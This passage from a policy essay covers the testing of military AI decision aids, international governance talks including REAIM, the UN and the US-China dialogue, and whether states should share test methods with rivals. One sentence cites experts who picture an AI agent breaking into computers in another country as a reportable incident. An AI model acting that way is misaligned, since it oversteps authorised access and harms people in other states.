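Allies who buy together can also demand more from a vendor, such as notice of updates and the right to run their own tests. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026), from the Japanese research institute JIIA, describes Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure AI and semiconductor supply chains, as an opportunity for US security partners. Partners that supply something the United States needs could ask for testing rights in return, though JIIA's broader concern is the fragmentation of military AI governance.

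Publishing test methods would help states that have no allies to pool with, and it would take little work, since many methods are already public. Minimum standards would go further, but it's hard to know whether a government is meeting them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under a 1987 missile treaty measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that the time for formal arms control may not have come, and discuss confidence-building measures, which rely on openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. A state might begin by announcing which kinds of decision aid it puts through independent trials.

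### Where the international talks stand

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have come closest to the subject. At A Coruña in February 2026, the outcome document of REAIM (2026), *Pathways to Action*, covered decision-support systems by name and stated that they should support human judgement, not replace it. It also calls for:

- robust testing, with each system tied to the defined uses for which its owners have tested and validated it
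- a period of training and familiarisation before operational use
- audit trails and a way to report incidents.

These are sensible and close to the methods above. But the document isn't binding and sets no error rates or sample sizes. It encourages states to share their approaches to legal reviews and risk assessment where national security allows, without mentioning test data or a buyer's right to test.

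Support has also fallen. *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, by Horowitz and Kahn, reports that about 60 countries endorsed each of the previous two documents, but only 35 endorsed this one at the summit. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45, including Ukraine and Pakistan but not the United States, China, India, Russia or Israel. The next summit is in Nairobi on 14 and 15 April 2027, and will concentrate on putting commitments into practice, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to host global military AI summit in Nairobi in 2027* (2026). The Standard's *Kenya to host global military AI Summit, a first for Africa* reports that the agenda should include standards for how governments deal with private technology providers. Test rights would fit naturally into those standards.

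The 2023 US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy also calls for rigorous testing of military AI within well-defined uses, and its sponsors meant it to cover decision support. It isn't binding either. Horowitz and Kahn refer to its capacity-building work as "previously done" and suggest that REAIM take over some of it. It is unclear how much of that work continues.

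The United Nations reports that its General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI in December 2025 by 167 votes to five. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but voted against this one because it feared a step towards a global governance regime, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The resolution led to a three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026, which Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls the first of its kind under UN auspices. The exchange was held partly because of targeting, but it was informal and set no testing standard. In the autumn debate, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*, the United States said the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", the Trump administration's preferred word for AI.

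A separate UN process covers autonomous weapons, but not software that advises an officer. In November 2026 its members agreed to keep working on a possible accord until 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to the Associated Press article *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The newest channel is between the United States and China. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the announcement in September. Early in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, and Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Such an exchange could help indirectly, because many decision aids are built around these models.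 But a model that passes its maker's tests can still fail when an army uses it with its own sensors and staff.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. In the Chinese account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. A decision aid already satisfies either version because a person formally makes the decision, even if that person is an officer approving 180 targets an hour.

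The two governments also plan a channel for reporting AI incidents. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected it to cover incidents like an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Both sides would first have to agree on a threshold for reporting. No plan made public so far would require either military to report a false warning from its own decision aid.

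REAIM and the Political Declaration cover the testing of decision aids, but only in general terms and without enforcement. The militaries of most concern are outside REAIM, and the United States seems to have lost interest in the Political Declaration.

### Should a state help its rival test?

A military seems to have good reason not to help a rival test its software. China's own experts have called the PLA's testing weak, and a Pentagon planner may welcome that weakness. If better methods let the PLA pick out its good prototypes, American forces would face better software. Another worry comes from Stafford and his co-authors' model, in which a state that feels safer may use a technology it would otherwise have left alone.

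But some of a rival's errors hurt both sides. When Oko gave a false warning of American missiles in 1983, the United States had as much reason as the Soviet Union to want the software to be accurate. A targeting aid that mistakes an airliner for a bomber, or a patrol for an invasion, could start a war that neither government wants.

Each argument is right about some tools, and a rough calculation with invented numbers shows how to tell which one applies. Suppose the chance of a deliberate war is 1 per cent a year, and that sharing a test method would make the rival's forces more effective in that war, adding X to our losses. Suppose sharing would also cut the yearly chance that the rival's software sets off an accidental war from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, and that our losses in such a war would be D. Sharing reduces our expected losses if 0.1 per cent of D is more than 1 per cent of X, which means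 D must be more than ten times X.

That condition is easy to meet for nuclear warning software, but almost certainly not for software that finds howitzers, because its mistakes in the middle of a war mostly waste the rival's shells. Aids that identify ships and aircraft in peacetime, around Taiwan for example, are probably closer to nuclear warning software.

States have good reason to publish methods for testing warning systems while keeping their own results secret. Test results show an enemy where to put decoys, but a method, such as testing a system on recorded sunlight, helps a rival avoid false alarms and reveals little about anyone else's weaknesses.

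Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. American and Chinese officers could write some together without either side revealing how its software works. They could start with a scenario about a false warning at midnight.
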